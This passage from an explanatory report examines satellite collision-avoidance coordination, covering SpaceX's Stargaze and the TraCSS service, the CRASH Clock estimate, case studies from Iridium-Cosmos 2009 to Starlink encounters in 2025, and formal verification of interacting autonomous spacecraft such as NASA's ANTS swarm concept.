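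Some operators withhold data for reasons other than saving effort, and no global treaty requires them to share it. Fakti.bg's *Dangerous proximity in space. SpaceX warns of unpredictable satellite maneuvers in orbit* mentions government restrictions in some countries and neglect by some American and European operators. UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after dangerous Starlink close approaches* reports that Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president for Starlink, said some operators see secrecy as a competitive or strategic advantage. A chart in his talk linked the problem largely to Chinese and Russian satellites. Rajiv Badial, an Amazon executive, replied that his company had no problem sharing data and coordinates every launch with SpaceX and other operators.

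In its report, SpaceX describes several other faults. Some operators upload nothing for long periods. Others send an ephemeris only before a planned maneuver or after radar has revealed a dangerous conjunction, which may leave too little time for screening. Some predictions drift steadily away from the satellite's real path, often because of unreliable thrusters or badly planned maneuvers. A few are physically implausible, such as a path that would bring a satellite in a stable circular orbit back to Earth. Many operators also don't keep their contact details available. If SpaceX can't reach an operator about a high-risk conjunction, it moves its own satellite.

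Overconfident predictions are harder to notice. In the earlier example, a predicted miss distance of 200 meters with an uncertainty of 100 meters gave a collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000. If the operator wrongly claims an uncertainty of 40 meters, the formula gives about 3 in 100 million, which is too low for even Starlink's software to trigger a maneuver on probability alone. A distance rule offers some protection against this error.

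Imprecise position data with an accurately stated uncertainty cause the opposite problem, unnecessary maneuvers. With an uncertainty of 1 kilometer, the same encounter has a collision probability of 1.2 in 100,000, which is too low for most operators to act on but 40 times Starlink's threshold. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international space safety association, told Pultarova that satellites are often "dodging ghosts" and burning fuel for nothing. An operator that shares no data can therefore cause its neighbors to make extra maneuvers even if its satellites never come close to theirs.

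Unannounced maneuvers leave the least time to react. WFTV reports that over six months SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of such a maneuver, or about 900 a day. The Space Force screens every eight hours, so if these maneuvers happen at random times, at least half of the encounters would be over before the next screening. *100 000 Starlink и 1 млн Starmind AI* (2026), a Russian-language account of SpaceX's announcement, says that not all of these approaches were high-risk.

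Starlink's own failures show a different pattern. SpaceX lists 22 events in which a satellite did not reduce the risk by as much as intended:

| Cause | Events |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking, mostly of objects that don't maneuver | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites without adequate screening or predictions | 5 |
| Outage of Space-Track.org, the website that distributes the US military's warnings | 3 |
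| Maneuvering satellite with a missing or inaccurate ephemeris | 2 |

Five of the twelve tracking failures involved one object, RBSP A, which has long booms and an elongated orbit. The launch problem arises because the Space Force takes from a day to several weeks to catalog new satellites, and pre-launch screening ends well before then. SpaceX releases its own satellites at about 300 kilometers, where few others fly, and arranges temporary catalog numbers in advance so it can submit their paths within hours.

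Only 2 of the 22 events involved a satellite that was maneuvering without a good ephemeris, although SpaceX devotes much of its report to this problem. Starlink may be good at compensating for missing or poor ephemerides. But an encounter that no sensor detected would not appear in SpaceX's list. SpaceX also created obstacles when it lost control of four Starlink satellites between late March and mid-June 2026, leaving other satellites to avoid them until they fell back into the atmosphere.

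### Stargaze and TraCSS

SpaceX built Stargaze to find satellites whose operators don't announce their movements. It uses star trackers, small cameras that satellites carry to work out which way they are pointing from the positions of the stars. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a network of nearly 30,000 of these cameras, which together record other objects crossing their fields of view about 30 million times a day. That would average about 1,000 sightings a day for each of the roughly 30,000 known objects in low Earth orbit, while conventional sensors provide only a limited number. The cameras probably record objects near Starlink's altitude far more often than others.

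Software uses these sightings to estimate each object's orbit and identify changes. In late 2025 it detected one unannounced maneuver early enough for a Starlink satellite to respond. According to UA.News, Nicolls estimates that the system tracks about 90% of the maneuvering satellites that cross Starlink's orbits. But an ephemeris can give a day's notice of a maneuver, which a camera can't detect until it has begun.

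Operators receive Stargaze's warnings only if they submit their own ephemerides. The platform also checks the accuracy of their predictions, which helps them find errors in their data. The entry condition is a sensible way to discourage free-riding, but it is a weak incentive for operators that keep their paths secret for strategic reasons, since Starlink's satellites avoid theirs anyway. Sayers (2026), in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle*, points out that SpaceX's solution depends on cooperation from its rivals. SpaceX's announcement doesn't name the operators that joined the closed trial.

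TraCSS, the US Department of Commerce's civilian warning service, had 17 pilot organizations in February 2026. By November it had 90, with more than 15,580 satellites between them, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026). Most of these satellites must be Starlink's, since SpaceX is one of the users and operates more than 11,000. The office's *TraCSS Update* also names Amazon, OneWeb, Iridium, Planet, Maxar and Intelsat as users.

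Thirteen governments, including those of Australia, Brazil, Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom, have accounts. China and Russia have none. The accounts are read-only, so they let a government see warnings about its country's satellites but don't commit anyone to share plans.

An official told Breaking Defense (2024) that the first version of TraCSS would issue warnings every four hours, instead of every eight as the military did. The office that runs TraCSS had planned to move beyond the pilot stage in January 2026, but in November it still called its users pilot users. It does not guarantee that the data are correct or that the service will be available. KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking website, reports that a function to help operators negotiate who moves is planned but not yet in service. Until it is, TraCSS users have to settle who moves outside the system.

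### The storm of May 2024

Satellites can disrupt one another's plans even when no two of them are in conflict. In May 2024, the strongest geomagnetic storm in decades heated and expanded the upper atmosphere, which slowed satellites in low orbits. Nearly half of all active satellites in low Earth orbit maneuvered within three days to maintain their altitude, according to research summarized by Thiele and colleagues. Starlink made up more than half of all working satellites at the time, so its engineered software probably commanded many of these maneuvers.

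Each satellite only had to correct its own orbit, and each correction was reasonable. But together the corrections made many existing predictions useless just as drag became hard to forecast. Collision assessment was very difficult during the storm and for some time afterward. In such conditions, position errors can easily reach several kilometers.

During the same storm, such errors could stop one fleet from maneuvering and keep another maneuvering constantly if the fleets use different thresholds. Suppose the uncertainty in the earlier formula grows to 3 kilometers and the combined radius is still 5 meters. Even if the best prediction is a direct hit, the probability of collision is only about 1.4 in a million. A satellite with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would never move, while one that used only Starlink's threshold would move for every predicted miss distance below about 5 kilometers.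 This example is simplified, because real uncertainties differ by direction and operators can override their software.

In *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (2026), Burak Oktenli warns that one fleet's maneuver can invalidate another fleet's forecast, prompt a second maneuver and create new conjunctions. He doesn't consider such a cascade inevitable, and the summary of the 2024 storm doesn't establish that one occurred. But the 1859 storm was at least twice as intense as the one in 2024, and a storm affects all operators at once, so it could cause both sides of a time-divided agreement to fail together.

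### The CRASH Clock

Thiele and colleagues wanted a measure of how much depends on satellites continuing to maneuver. Their CRASH Clock estimates how long it would take, on average, for two tracked objects in low Earth orbit to come close enough for a possible collision if all maneuvers stopped and nobody could control the satellites' orientation. (The name stands for Collision Realization And Significant Harm.)

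The calculation treats satellites like molecules in a gas. In a thin shell around Earth, the expected number of collisions per second is

Γ = ½ × n² × A × v × V

where n is the number of satellites per cubic kilometer, A the area within which two of them might collide, v their typical relative speed and V the volume of the shell. The factor of one half avoids counting each pair twice. For a shell 30 kilometers thick around Starlink's former main altitude of 550 kilometers, the researchers get 0.09 possible collisions a day, or one every 11 days. The Clock adds up such rates for all altitudes and for debris and rocket bodies as well. If its value is T, the chance of at least one possible collision within time t is 1 − exp(−t/T).

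| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| January 2021 | 62 days | 1.6% |
| January 2024 | 6.8 days | 14% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

The values before May 2026 also appear on the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page. The percentages apply to low Earth orbit as a whole, but Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* describes the 17% as the risk to an average satellite, which would be a risk thousands of times higher.

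The estimated times depend heavily on what counts as a possible collision. The researchers use a distance of 10 meters between the centers of two satellites, because Starlink's newer satellites are about 29 meters long and might be turned in any direction, though two satellites that close might still miss each other. With a distance of 4.8 meters, based on average satellite areas, and correspondingly smaller distances for debris, the estimate for June 2025 rises from 5.5 to 23 days and the estimate for 2018 rises from 164 to 701 days. With both sets of distances, the time fell by a factor of about 30, so the trend is much more certain than the number of days.

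*Crash clock says satellites in orbit are three days from disaster* (O'Callaghan, 2025) reported the researchers' initial estimate of 2.8 days. After feedback from other researchers, the team revised the estimate to 5.5 days for June 2025. The figure of 2.5 days for May 2026 comes from the revised work, so comparing it with the initial 2.8 days would hide how much the Clock has fallen since June 2025.

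One objection is that satellites in a constellation don't fly at random. Operators space them to avoid one another, and that pattern would take time to break down after control was lost. Thiele and colleagues accept that this could change the value in practice, but reply that a simulation starting from the satellites' real orbits agreed with the formula to within a factor of two. That comparison covered approaches within 1 kilometer and 100 meters, not actual collisions, and the simulation left out atmospheric drag.

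The scenario is also extreme. The Space-Track.org outage led to three missed Starlink maneuvers, not a complete loss of control. The Clock also does not measure how long the resulting debris would last, so it does not reflect the faster cleanup in lower orbits. In January 2026 SpaceX announced that it would lower most of its fleet, partly because fewer other objects fly at lower altitudes, and Hyman notes in *Our increasingly cluttered skies* that failed satellites also fall back sooner from there.

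Some experts are calmer about the situation. Giovanni Lavezzi, who studies orbital capacity at MIT, considers it under control for now, though he asks how far operators can push the limits, according to Forbes BiH's *Muskovi sateliti zagušuju Zemljinu orbitu*. Jonny Dyer, who heads the satellite company Muon Space, thinks negligent or malicious operators are a greater danger than the number of satellites. The Clock can't settle that disagreement because it is calculated from orbits alone. Its value would be the same whether every operator published its plans or none did.

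## Collisions and near misses that involved failed coordination

The best evidence of how coordination breaks down between two particular satellites comes from the few encounters described in detail, since a measure like the CRASH Clock can't show this. People made most of the decisions in these encounters. Where software planned or carried out a maneuver, it was, as far as the accounts show, engineered automation rather than a learned policy. Many of the accounts come from one of the parties, so they are more reliable about what that party did than about why the other did nothing.

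### Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, 2009

On 10 February 2009, the communications satellite Iridium 33 hit Cosmos 2251, a defunct Russian satellite, nearly 800 kilometers above Siberia. By September 2010, US trackers had cataloged 1,875 fragments larger than 10 centimeters, according to the Secure World Foundation (2012).

Iridium knew its own satellite's position and plans but had only the simplified orbits that the US government published for Cosmos 2251, which could be off by 1 or 2 kilometers even before anyone projected them forward. The US military had much better data on both satellites but did not release them, and it had no channel for companies to report planned maneuvers. Shepperd, who works at Iridium and was there on the day of the collision, writes in *Subsequent Assessment of the Collision between Iridium 33 and COSMOS 2251* that Iridium and the military each had half of the information,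 and that neither half was enough to reveal the danger.

On 9 February, Iridium's staff planned two small burns to bring the satellite back into position with its neighbors. They made the burns the next morning, the second about nine hours before the collision. Together the burns changed the satellite's speed by about 4 millimeters per second. By the approximation used earlier for a small push along the orbit, this shifted the satellite by roughly 400 meters before the encounter. Based on the military's data from 9 February, which didn't include the burns, the two satellites were expected to pass about 230 meters apart.

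Iridium didn't tell the military about the burns, and the military didn't warn Iridium about Cosmos 2251. CelesTrak's *Iridium 33/Cosmos 2251 Collision* recounts that the website's public service predicted a close approach in all 14 reports of the preceding week, at distances between 117 meters and 1.8 kilometers, but the encounter never ranked among the ten most serious. Iridium could not have acted on such rough predictions without maneuvering far too often.

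In 2011 the military released archived data so that Iridium could replay the event. Shepperd has since repeated the calculation with newer software. These are his results for the day when Iridium planned the burns:

| Data used | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| Military data on both satellites, without the burns | Practically zero |
| The same data, with the planned burns added | 1 in 100 million |
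| Iridium's prediction for its own satellite, military data on Cosmos 2251 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same, with Iridium's more cautious estimate of its own errors | 1 in 30 |

Iridium normally used the cautious estimate, so it would have rejected the burns if it had had the military's data. Shepperd calculates that even after the burns, Iridium could have had the satellite fire its thrusters again by 15:45, about 70 minutes before the collision. However, the second row shows that the military's data and Iridium's plan together still gave a very low probability of collision, because the predicted gap was about 60 meters and the military's stated uncertainty was too small to cover it. Shepperd had to guess the size of Cosmos 2251 from drawings, which affects all the figures.

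Accounts differ on who should have prevented the collision. A writer in The Space Review blames the US military for failing to act, since it had the best catalog in the world but screened only a limited list of satellites and had apparently stopped warning Iridium. Shepperd spreads the responsibility more evenly. Both views can be right, because the military's data showed no collision on their own. But if the military had told Iridium about a pass at 230 meters, Iridium could have checked that against its planned burns.

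Hejduk and colleagues warn that two operators could maneuver their satellites into each other, and they cite this collision as a very similar situation. Taken literally, the comparison is wrong, because Cosmos 2251 couldn't maneuver and Iridium 33 wasn't trying to avoid anything. But in both situations, one party changes course without knowing where the other object will be, while those who do know are unaware of the change. The collision is therefore good evidence that an undisclosed routine maneuver can turn a miss into a hit, but not evidence of how often two avoidance maneuvers cancel each other out.

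### DART and its target, 2005

In an earlier collision, NASA's DART spacecraft hit MUBLCOM, an old communications satellite that it was supposed to approach without help from the ground. The collision had nothing to do with separate operators or missing agreements. MUBLCOM carried a GPS receiver and reflectors for DART's laser sensor, and it didn't maneuver. DART's software was mostly a timed sequence of fixed commands.

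According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, DART's main GPS receiver measured the spacecraft's velocity with an error of about 0.6 meters per second. The navigation software's estimates kept drifting away from the measurements, and about every three minutes the software restarted with the same faulty velocity. The team had known about the receiver's error but never installed the correction. A late software change, which the team did not test properly, prevented the calculations from converging.

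DART had to pass through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 meters, about 200 meters behind its target, MUBLCOM, before its laser sensor would begin to measure distance. It missed the sphere by less than 2 meters. The sensor kept supplying the direction to MUBLCOM, with growing accuracy, so DART steered straight at the satellite without measuring its distance. Its collision-avoidance function switched on 83 seconds before contact but relied on the same navigation data. At impact, DART was closing at 1.5 meters per second, while its software estimated that it was 130 meters away and retreating.

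Ground staff saw that DART was using too much fuel, but the designers had given them no way to send commands because the mission was meant to demonstrate autonomy. Both DART and MUBLCOM, the satellite it hit, survived. The impact pushed MUBLCOM into a higher orbit, and it resumed work after an automatic reset.

The parties hardly dispute the technical sequence of events. The investigators partly blamed the way NASA had bought the mission, which left most design decisions to the contractor. NASA headquarters disagreed and considered the method sound if managers applied it with enough rigor and outside review. NASA has not released the full report because of export controls, so outsiders have only the summary.

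The target had no goals of its own and behaved exactly as DART's designers expected, so exchanging plans would not have helped. A backup that used a separate source of data might have helped. Two operators that rely on the same incorrect ephemeris also lack an independent check on their data.

### Aeolus and Starlink 44, 2019

In the encounter between ESA's Aeolus and SpaceX's Starlink 44, both operators initially had the same warning and agreed about it. According to a SpaceX statement reproduced in *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*, the two teams last exchanged emails on 28 August, when the probability of collision was about 1 in 50,000 and neither thought a maneuver was necessary.

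The estimated probability of a collision later rose to about 1 in 600, but SpaceX's staff missed ESA's messages about the increase. SpaceX blamed a bug in its on-call alert system and said it would otherwise have discussed with ESA which satellite should move. ESA treated SpaceX's earlier answer as final and moved its satellite, Aeolus.

SpaceX's answer that it would not act was useful to ESA, which could plan its maneuver on the assumption that Starlink 44 would stay on its predicted path. But SpaceX had based that answer on a much lower estimate of the risk. The alert fault that interrupted the conversation may also have kept Starlink 44 on that path. If the alert had worked, SpaceX staff might have moved the satellite before writing to ESA, and ESA's assumption would have been wrong.

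Early press reports criticized SpaceX for refusing to move. ESA's Holger Krag said at the time that nobody was at fault, and called for traffic rules and for automated coordination to replace email. In April 2021, SpaceNews reported that ESA's director of operations, Rolf Densing, recalled a close call in which coordination "did not work very well," but said SpaceX had been very cooperative since.

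In these accounts, people made the decisions on both sides. The software that failed was meant to page staff, not steer satellites. An agreed rule about which satellite moves would have made the missed messages matter much less.

### OneWeb-0178 and Starlink-1546, 2021

Nineteen months later, SpaceX and OneWeb were in close contact before an encounter but gave conflicting accounts of it afterward. OneWeb-0178 had launched on 25 March 2021 and was climbing past Starlink-1546, which was orbiting at about 450 kilometers. According to OneWeb, the Space Force estimated on 30 March that the satellites would pass within 60 meters of each other on 3 April, with a 1.3% chance of collision.

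According to a chronology that SpaceX's director of satellite policy sent to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) (Goldman, 2021), OneWeb first wrote to SpaceX on the evening of 1 April, and SpaceX replied within minutes. SpaceX explained that its satellite's automatic system was working and would typically maneuver about 12 hours before the encounter if the risk exceeded 1 in 100,000.

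The two companies spoke twice on 2 April. In the first call, according to Goldman, OneWeb acknowledged that its predictions understated their uncertainty, so SpaceX gave less weight to warnings based on them. SpaceX offered to move its satellite manually, but both sides agreed to wait for new tracking data. When they spoke again less than two hours later, the Space Force had sent no new data. SpaceX still wanted to wait, but OneWeb needed more time to prepare a maneuver and decided to move its own satellite. At OneWeb's request, SpaceX switched off Starlink-1546's automatic avoidance.

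OneWeb-0178 maneuvered the next morning. The Space Force put the actual distance at 1,120 meters, and the tracking company LeoLabs put it at 1,072 meters.

OneWeb's head of government affairs, Chris McLaughlin, first told The Verge that SpaceX had disabled the system so that OneWeb could maneuver safely. That fits Goldman's chronology. But McLaughlin later told The Wall Street Journal that SpaceX had said it could do nothing to avoid a collision and had therefore switched the system off. SpaceX called this false and reported that, at a meeting with the FCC on 20 April, OneWeb had offered to retract its statements. OneWeb replied the next day that it had made no such offer and stood by its story, but it praised the exchange of data between the two engineering teams at that meeting.

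The companies also disagree about how dangerous the encounter was. SpaceX says there was no close call, because the probability of collision had fallen below any usual threshold before OneWeb moved. Its account is more detailed and includes times that others could check. But the satellites passed more than a kilometer apart after OneWeb's maneuver, so that distance can't show how close they would have come without it. By SpaceX's own figures, the probability during the discussions was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, above the level at which its satellites maneuvered.

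Both companies had reasons to argue in public. SpaceX was asking the FCC for permission to lower the orbits of 2,825 planned satellites, which OneWeb and other companies opposed. On 14 April OneWeb had proposed that the FCC forbid SpaceX from relying solely on its automated system.

There is little sign that either company tried to make the other move its satellite during the encounter. SpaceX offered to move, but OneWeb chose to do so itself. OneWeb had to commit earlier than SpaceX and couldn't be sure that Starlink's software wouldn't move the other satellite afterward. Switching the software off solved this problem, but it required a phone call and left the Starlink satellite without automatic protection for a time. The list of claims developed for NASA's Starling mission was meant to make such calls unnecessary.

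In March 2020, the same two companies had used automation without such trouble. After discussing a conjunction between OneWeb-0052 and Starlink-1057, they let the Starlink satellite avoid it automatically.

### China's space station and two Starlink satellites, 2021

OneWeb and SpaceX reached each other, but it is unclear whether anyone made contact in the case of China's space station. *Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities* (Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations, 2021) describes two encounters with the station, which orbited at about 390 kilometers with astronauts on board.

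Starlink-1095 orbited at about 555 kilometers for more than a year, then descended to about 382 kilometers in May and June 2021. China's space station moved to avoid it on 1 July, and moved again on 21 October to avoid Starlink-2305. China said that Starlink-2305 was maneuvering continuously, that its maneuver strategy was unknown, and that its position was hard to predict.

The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) quotes an analysis by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who used public orbital data to confirm that the approaches had happened. He estimated that each would have been within about a kilometer if the station had not maneuvered. In July, Starlink-1095 also seems to have made a small avoidance burn around the same time as the station. If so, both spacecraft moved to avoid each other without either operator knowing the other's plan. In October,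 Starlink-2305 apparently made no avoidance burn.

McDowell's distances are uncertain because he had to use the same kind of rough public data that proved inadequate for Iridium. It is still plausible that both spacecraft maneuvered in July. SpaceX told the FCC in August 2021 that its satellites took responsibility for moving by default. That arrangement works well when the other operator knows about it and trusts it, but controllers with a crew to protect and no way to contact SpaceX could hardly count on it.

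The United States replied in January 2022 that its Space Command had not found a significant probability of collision in either case, so an emergency warning wasn't necessary. It also said it knew of no Chinese attempt to contact Space Command, SpaceX or any other US body before the complaint to the UN, according to the South China Morning Post's *SpaceX satellites’ encounters with Chinese space station were not emergencies, US says*. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, said Chinese authorities had emailed the US side several times after the incidents and received no answer. Both statements could be true if the emails went to an inbox that nobody checked.

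Information may also have been lost on the American side. Bill Gerstenmaier, a SpaceX vice president, said in November 2021 that the company checked its satellites' paths against both space stations and passed the results to the State Department, but didn't know what happened to them after that.

The governments also disagreed over what counts as dangerous. Zhao rejected the idea that the United States could set the threshold for an emergency by itself (Zhao 2022, a China Daily report by a different Zhao). An article in The Space Review called it puzzling that a predicted pass within a kilometer had triggered no warning, when NASA considers moving the International Space Station for objects expected inside a box measuring 4 by 50 by 50 kilometers. Goldman's filing may explain this. It said the Space Force alerted operators only if the predicted distance was below 1 kilometer and the collision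 probability was above 1 in 10,000. An encounter could therefore be close enough to worry a crew's controllers and still not meet the American criteria. It isn't clear whether the United States applied exactly these criteria to the Chinese station.

In February 2022, China began publishing its space station's orbit every day. Other operators could then see where the station was, but this basic data format has no field for planned maneuvers.

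### The unannounced maneuver of late 2025

An encounter in late 2025 resembled the Iridium collision, except that someone noticed the maneuver in time. A Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 meters from another operator's satellite. That operator didn't share its plans, and five hours before the encounter its satellite maneuvered, reducing the predicted distance to about 60 meters.

SpaceX reports that Stargaze, its network of star trackers, quickly detected the change and sent new warnings. Within an hour of the detection, the Starlink satellite had planned a maneuver that brought the risk back to zero. SpaceX believes that slower tracking, slower screening or a need for human approval might have prevented the maneuver. The claim about screening is plausible because the Space Force's next screening could have been up to eight hours away.

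A small maneuver would have been enough to create the danger. A push of about 17 centimeters per second along the orbit shifts a satellite by some 9 kilometers in five hours. The other operator might have made a routine correction without checking for nearby satellites, even though SpaceX publishes its satellites' predicted paths every hour, or it might have checked and misjudged the result.

It is impossible to tell which of these happened, because SpaceX's account is the only one. The company gave the account while introducing Stargaze and named neither the satellite nor its operator. It also didn't report the probability of collision after the maneuver, which would depend on how precisely Stargaze had measured the new path. The case is reasonable evidence that fast automation can compensate when a nearby operator doesn't communicate. The automated response worked because only one side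 reacted. If the other satellite had corrected its course again at the last moment, Starlink's software would have had even less time to respond.

### The satellite from a Chinese launch, December 2025

In a second Starlink encounter from around the same time, a satellite passed roughly 200 meters from Starlink-6079 at an altitude of 560 kilometers. It was one of nine that the Chinese company CAS Space had launched about two days earlier, on 9 December 2025, on a Kinetica 1 rocket.

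*Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says* quotes SpaceX's Michael Nicolls as saying that, as far as the company knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with operators of existing satellites. Tracking data on the new satellites did not arrive in time for Starlink-6079 to avoid the approach, and automatic avoidance software can't respond to an object it has no data on.

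Ma's *Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach* reports that the Chinese companies involved responded after Nicolls's post drew attention to the incident. CAS Space pointed out that the approach happened after the period in which launch companies usually check for collisions. This doesn't contradict Nicolls, because a launch company can finish its checks before the satellites' owners begin to share predictions, leaving several days in which nobody is clearly responsible. The approach may be one of the five failures involving newly launched satellites that SpaceX reported to the FCC for the six months beginning in December 2025.

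SpaceX's accounts do not connect this satellite with the unannounced maneuver, and the details differ. The unannounced maneuver, by a satellite that was already maneuvering, led to a predicted distance of 60 meters, and Starlink responded. The satellite described here was newly deployed and passed at 200 meters before Starlink could respond.

According to Fakti.bg, SpaceX's Nicolls presented evidence of other close approaches at the International Astronautical Congress in 2026, showing footage from Starlink's onboard cameras of foreign satellites passing a few tens of meters away. Fakti.bg doesn't identify the satellites or give dates, so it isn't possible to reconstruct what either operator knew or decided.

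### Why these cases give no failure rate

Publicized cases are not enough to calculate how often coordination fails, because they do not show how many encounters required it or in how many of those it failed. The Starlink cases described here cover six encounters in a little over six years. But if every close approach within four hours of an unannounced maneuver counted as a failure, the total would be about 164,000 in six months, by SpaceX's own figure.

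The cases also became public for reasons that have little to do with how typical they were. Collisions are hard to hide, and those who publicized the near misses had reasons to do so. ESA wanted automated traffic management, OneWeb and SpaceX were arguing before a regulator, China was lodging a diplomatic complaint, and SpaceX wanted other operators to share their plans. Starlink appears in all the cases after 2009 partly because it is the largest constellation and partly because accusations by or against it attract attention. Two operators with no such dispute could have had an equally close encounter without disclosing it.

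Successful coordination is even less visible. The peaceful settlement between OneWeb and SpaceX in March 2020 is on record only because SpaceX mentioned it a year later while defending itself. When two operators each wait for the other to act and their satellites pass safely by luck, they have no reason to report it either, and they may not realize that anything went wrong.

### The cases by cause

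Most of the encounters had more than one cause, so choosing the main one requires judgment. The Aeolus encounter could count as a technical fault because of the paging bug, but the bug mattered only because the operators had no rule to fall back on. The two encounters with China's space station belong in different groups if McDowell is right that both spacecraft moved in July.

Opposed interests were not the main cause of any of these incidents. They are much clearer in the arguments afterward than in the decisions beforehand, and none of the accounts describes an operator holding course to force the other to move. However, such a standoff would be hard to recognize from outside.

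| Main cause | Case | What else contributed | Effect of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, 2009 | Nobody had the task of checking Iridium's maneuvers against accurate data | None; staff planned the burns |
| Missing information | China's space station and Starlink-2305, October 2021 | No working contact; different ideas of danger | May have worsened it, because the satellite's frequent maneuvers were hard to predict |
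| Missing information | Starlink and an unnamed satellite, late 2025 | Possibly deliberate secrecy | Relieved it; software responded within an hour |
| Unclear responsibility | Aeolus and Starlink 44, 2019 | Fault in SpaceX's paging system | None evident; people made the decisions |
| Unclear responsibility | Starlink-6079 and a newly launched satellite, December 2025 | Tracking data came too late | None evident; the software lacked the data to help |
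| Incompatible plans | OneWeb-0178 and Starlink-1546, 2021 | Different commitment points; understated uncertainty | Worsened it slightly, until staff switched the software off |
| Incompatible plans (probably) | China's space station and Starlink-1095, July 2021 | No working contact | May have worsened it, if Starlink's software moved the satellite |
| Opposed interests | None | Commercial and political rivalry shaped several later accounts | Not applicable |
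| Technical fault | DART and MUBLCOM, 2005 | Poor testing; no way to send commands | Caused it |

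## Verifying and supervising satellites that act together

Except in the DART collision, testing either satellite alone would not have revealed the problem in these encounters, which was that one side acted without the other's knowledge. Operators normally test their software against a simulator. If the other simulated objects hold their course, the test shows how the software handles debris but not a satellite that reacts.

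### Two correct rules and an endless exchange

In a simple example, two satellites with different operators can each fly at either 550 or 552 kilometers. Both operators have written the same sensible rule that a satellite moves to the other altitude if another satellite is at its own. The rule works after one maneuver if the other satellite stays at its altitude.

Now both satellites are at 550 kilometers. They receive the same screening results at midnight, and both climb. The results at 08:00 show them together again at 552 kilometers, so both descend. This continues until someone intervenes or the fuel runs out. Each move takes a speed change of about 1.1 meters per second, so satellites with enough fuel for 100 meters per second would run out in about a month.

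If one satellite had acted an hour before the other, the second would have found its altitude free and stayed there. A test with slightly different timing would have missed the problem. In *Experiences applying Formal Approaches in the Development of Swarm-Based Space Exploration Systems*, Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues describe such errors as typical of systems in which many processes run at once. The errors depend on when messages arrive, so engineers rarely find them by feeding in sample data and checking the results.

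The operators could fix the rule by having each satellite toss a coin before it moves. The satellites would then have a 1 in 2 chance of separating in each round, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of still being together after ten rounds. This works even if only one operator adopts it.

Computer scientists call behavior emergent when it arises from the interaction of components and is hard to predict from the components alone. Some swarm designers rely on emergent behavior, but Rouff and colleagues warn that replacing one part of such a system, as an operator does when updating software, can change the behavior of the whole in unexpected ways.

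### How the number of joint states grows

A model checker is a program that works through every state a system can reach and looks for violations of a stated requirement. In the example, the requirement would be that the satellites eventually stay at different altitudes. There are only four combinations of altitudes, so a model checker would find the loop immediately.

But the number of combinations multiplies with every satellite. If each of n satellites can be in k states, the group can be in kⁿ. Rouff and colleagues describe a spacecraft with three states (communicating, reasoning and processing data) and 14 possible actions:

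| Spacecraft | Joint states (3ⁿ) | Joint actions in one step (14ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 14 |
| 2 | 9 | 196 |
| 5 | 243 | 537,824 |
| 10 | 59,049 | about 289 billion |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | about 8 × 10²² |

A computer checking a million joint actions per second would need a little over three days to check one step for ten spacecraft, and about 2.7 billion years for twenty.

If the spacecraft are identical, verifiers only need to count how many are in each state, not track which ones. For 1,000 spacecraft with three possible states each, this reduces the number of joint states from a 478-digit number to 501,501. This method does not work if the spacecraft differ. Rouff and colleagues expect even identical members of a swarm to become different as they learn from different surroundings, and satellites of different operators usually differ from the start. Testers have traditionally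 handled large numbers of states by simplifying the model, which can hide the errors they are looking for.

### NASA's methods for an asteroid swarm

Rouff and colleagues studied this problem for the Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm (ANTS), a NASA concept for exploring the asteroid belt with 1,000 spacecraft of about one kilogram each. About 80% would be workers, each with one scientific instrument. Leaders would decide which asteroids to study, and messengers would carry information between the spacecraft and to Earth. The planners expected to lose 60% to 70% of the swarm. Ground controllers would be too far away to make decisions in time or to correct software errors, and they might never see some of those errors.

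The mission planners considered techniques for the spacecraft including neural networks and onboard planning software, but the verification work examined written descriptions, not working software of either kind. The researchers chose four formal methods, which are mathematical languages precise enough for proofs, and used each to describe part of a leader's behavior. The table combines their findings with those of an earlier paper by Rouff, Vanderbilt and colleagues, *Properties of a Formal Method for Prediction of Emergent Behaviors*.

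| Method | What it could express | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP) | Messages between spacecraft, and errors caused by the order in which they arrive | Calculations on data, and any way to evaluate emergent behavior |
| Weighted Synchronous Calculus of Communicating Systems (WSCCS) | How often, and with what priority, a leader chooses each action | A memory for goals, and effective tools for more than two spacecraft |
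| Unity Logic | Actions as true or false statements, which allows proofs | Any account of why a spacecraft chooses an action |
| X-Machines | A memory of the mission's goals and of what the leader knows | Predictions about several spacecraft together |

WSCCS came closest to predicting emergent behavior, and biologists had already used it to model social insects. Each action has a weight. When a leader is communicating, the weights of its available actions add up to 400, and sending a message to a worker has a weight of 50, so the leader does this with a probability of 12.5%. Adding up the weights for each type of action gives the chances for the leader's next step:

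| Current state | Communicating next | Reasoning next | Processing next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Reasoning | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Processing | 0% | 50% | 50% |

After many steps, the leader is equally likely to be in any of the three states. This is a prediction, since nobody wrote it into the description directly, but it covers only one leader and leaves out any influence that leaders have on one another.

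Formal descriptions also need checking, and the one in this example seems to contain a mistake. In WSCCS, an action never happens while one with a higher priority is available, and the published description gives reasoning the highest priority once a leader starts reasoning. Read literally, the description would keep the leader reasoning forever, but according to the table it moves on three times out of four.

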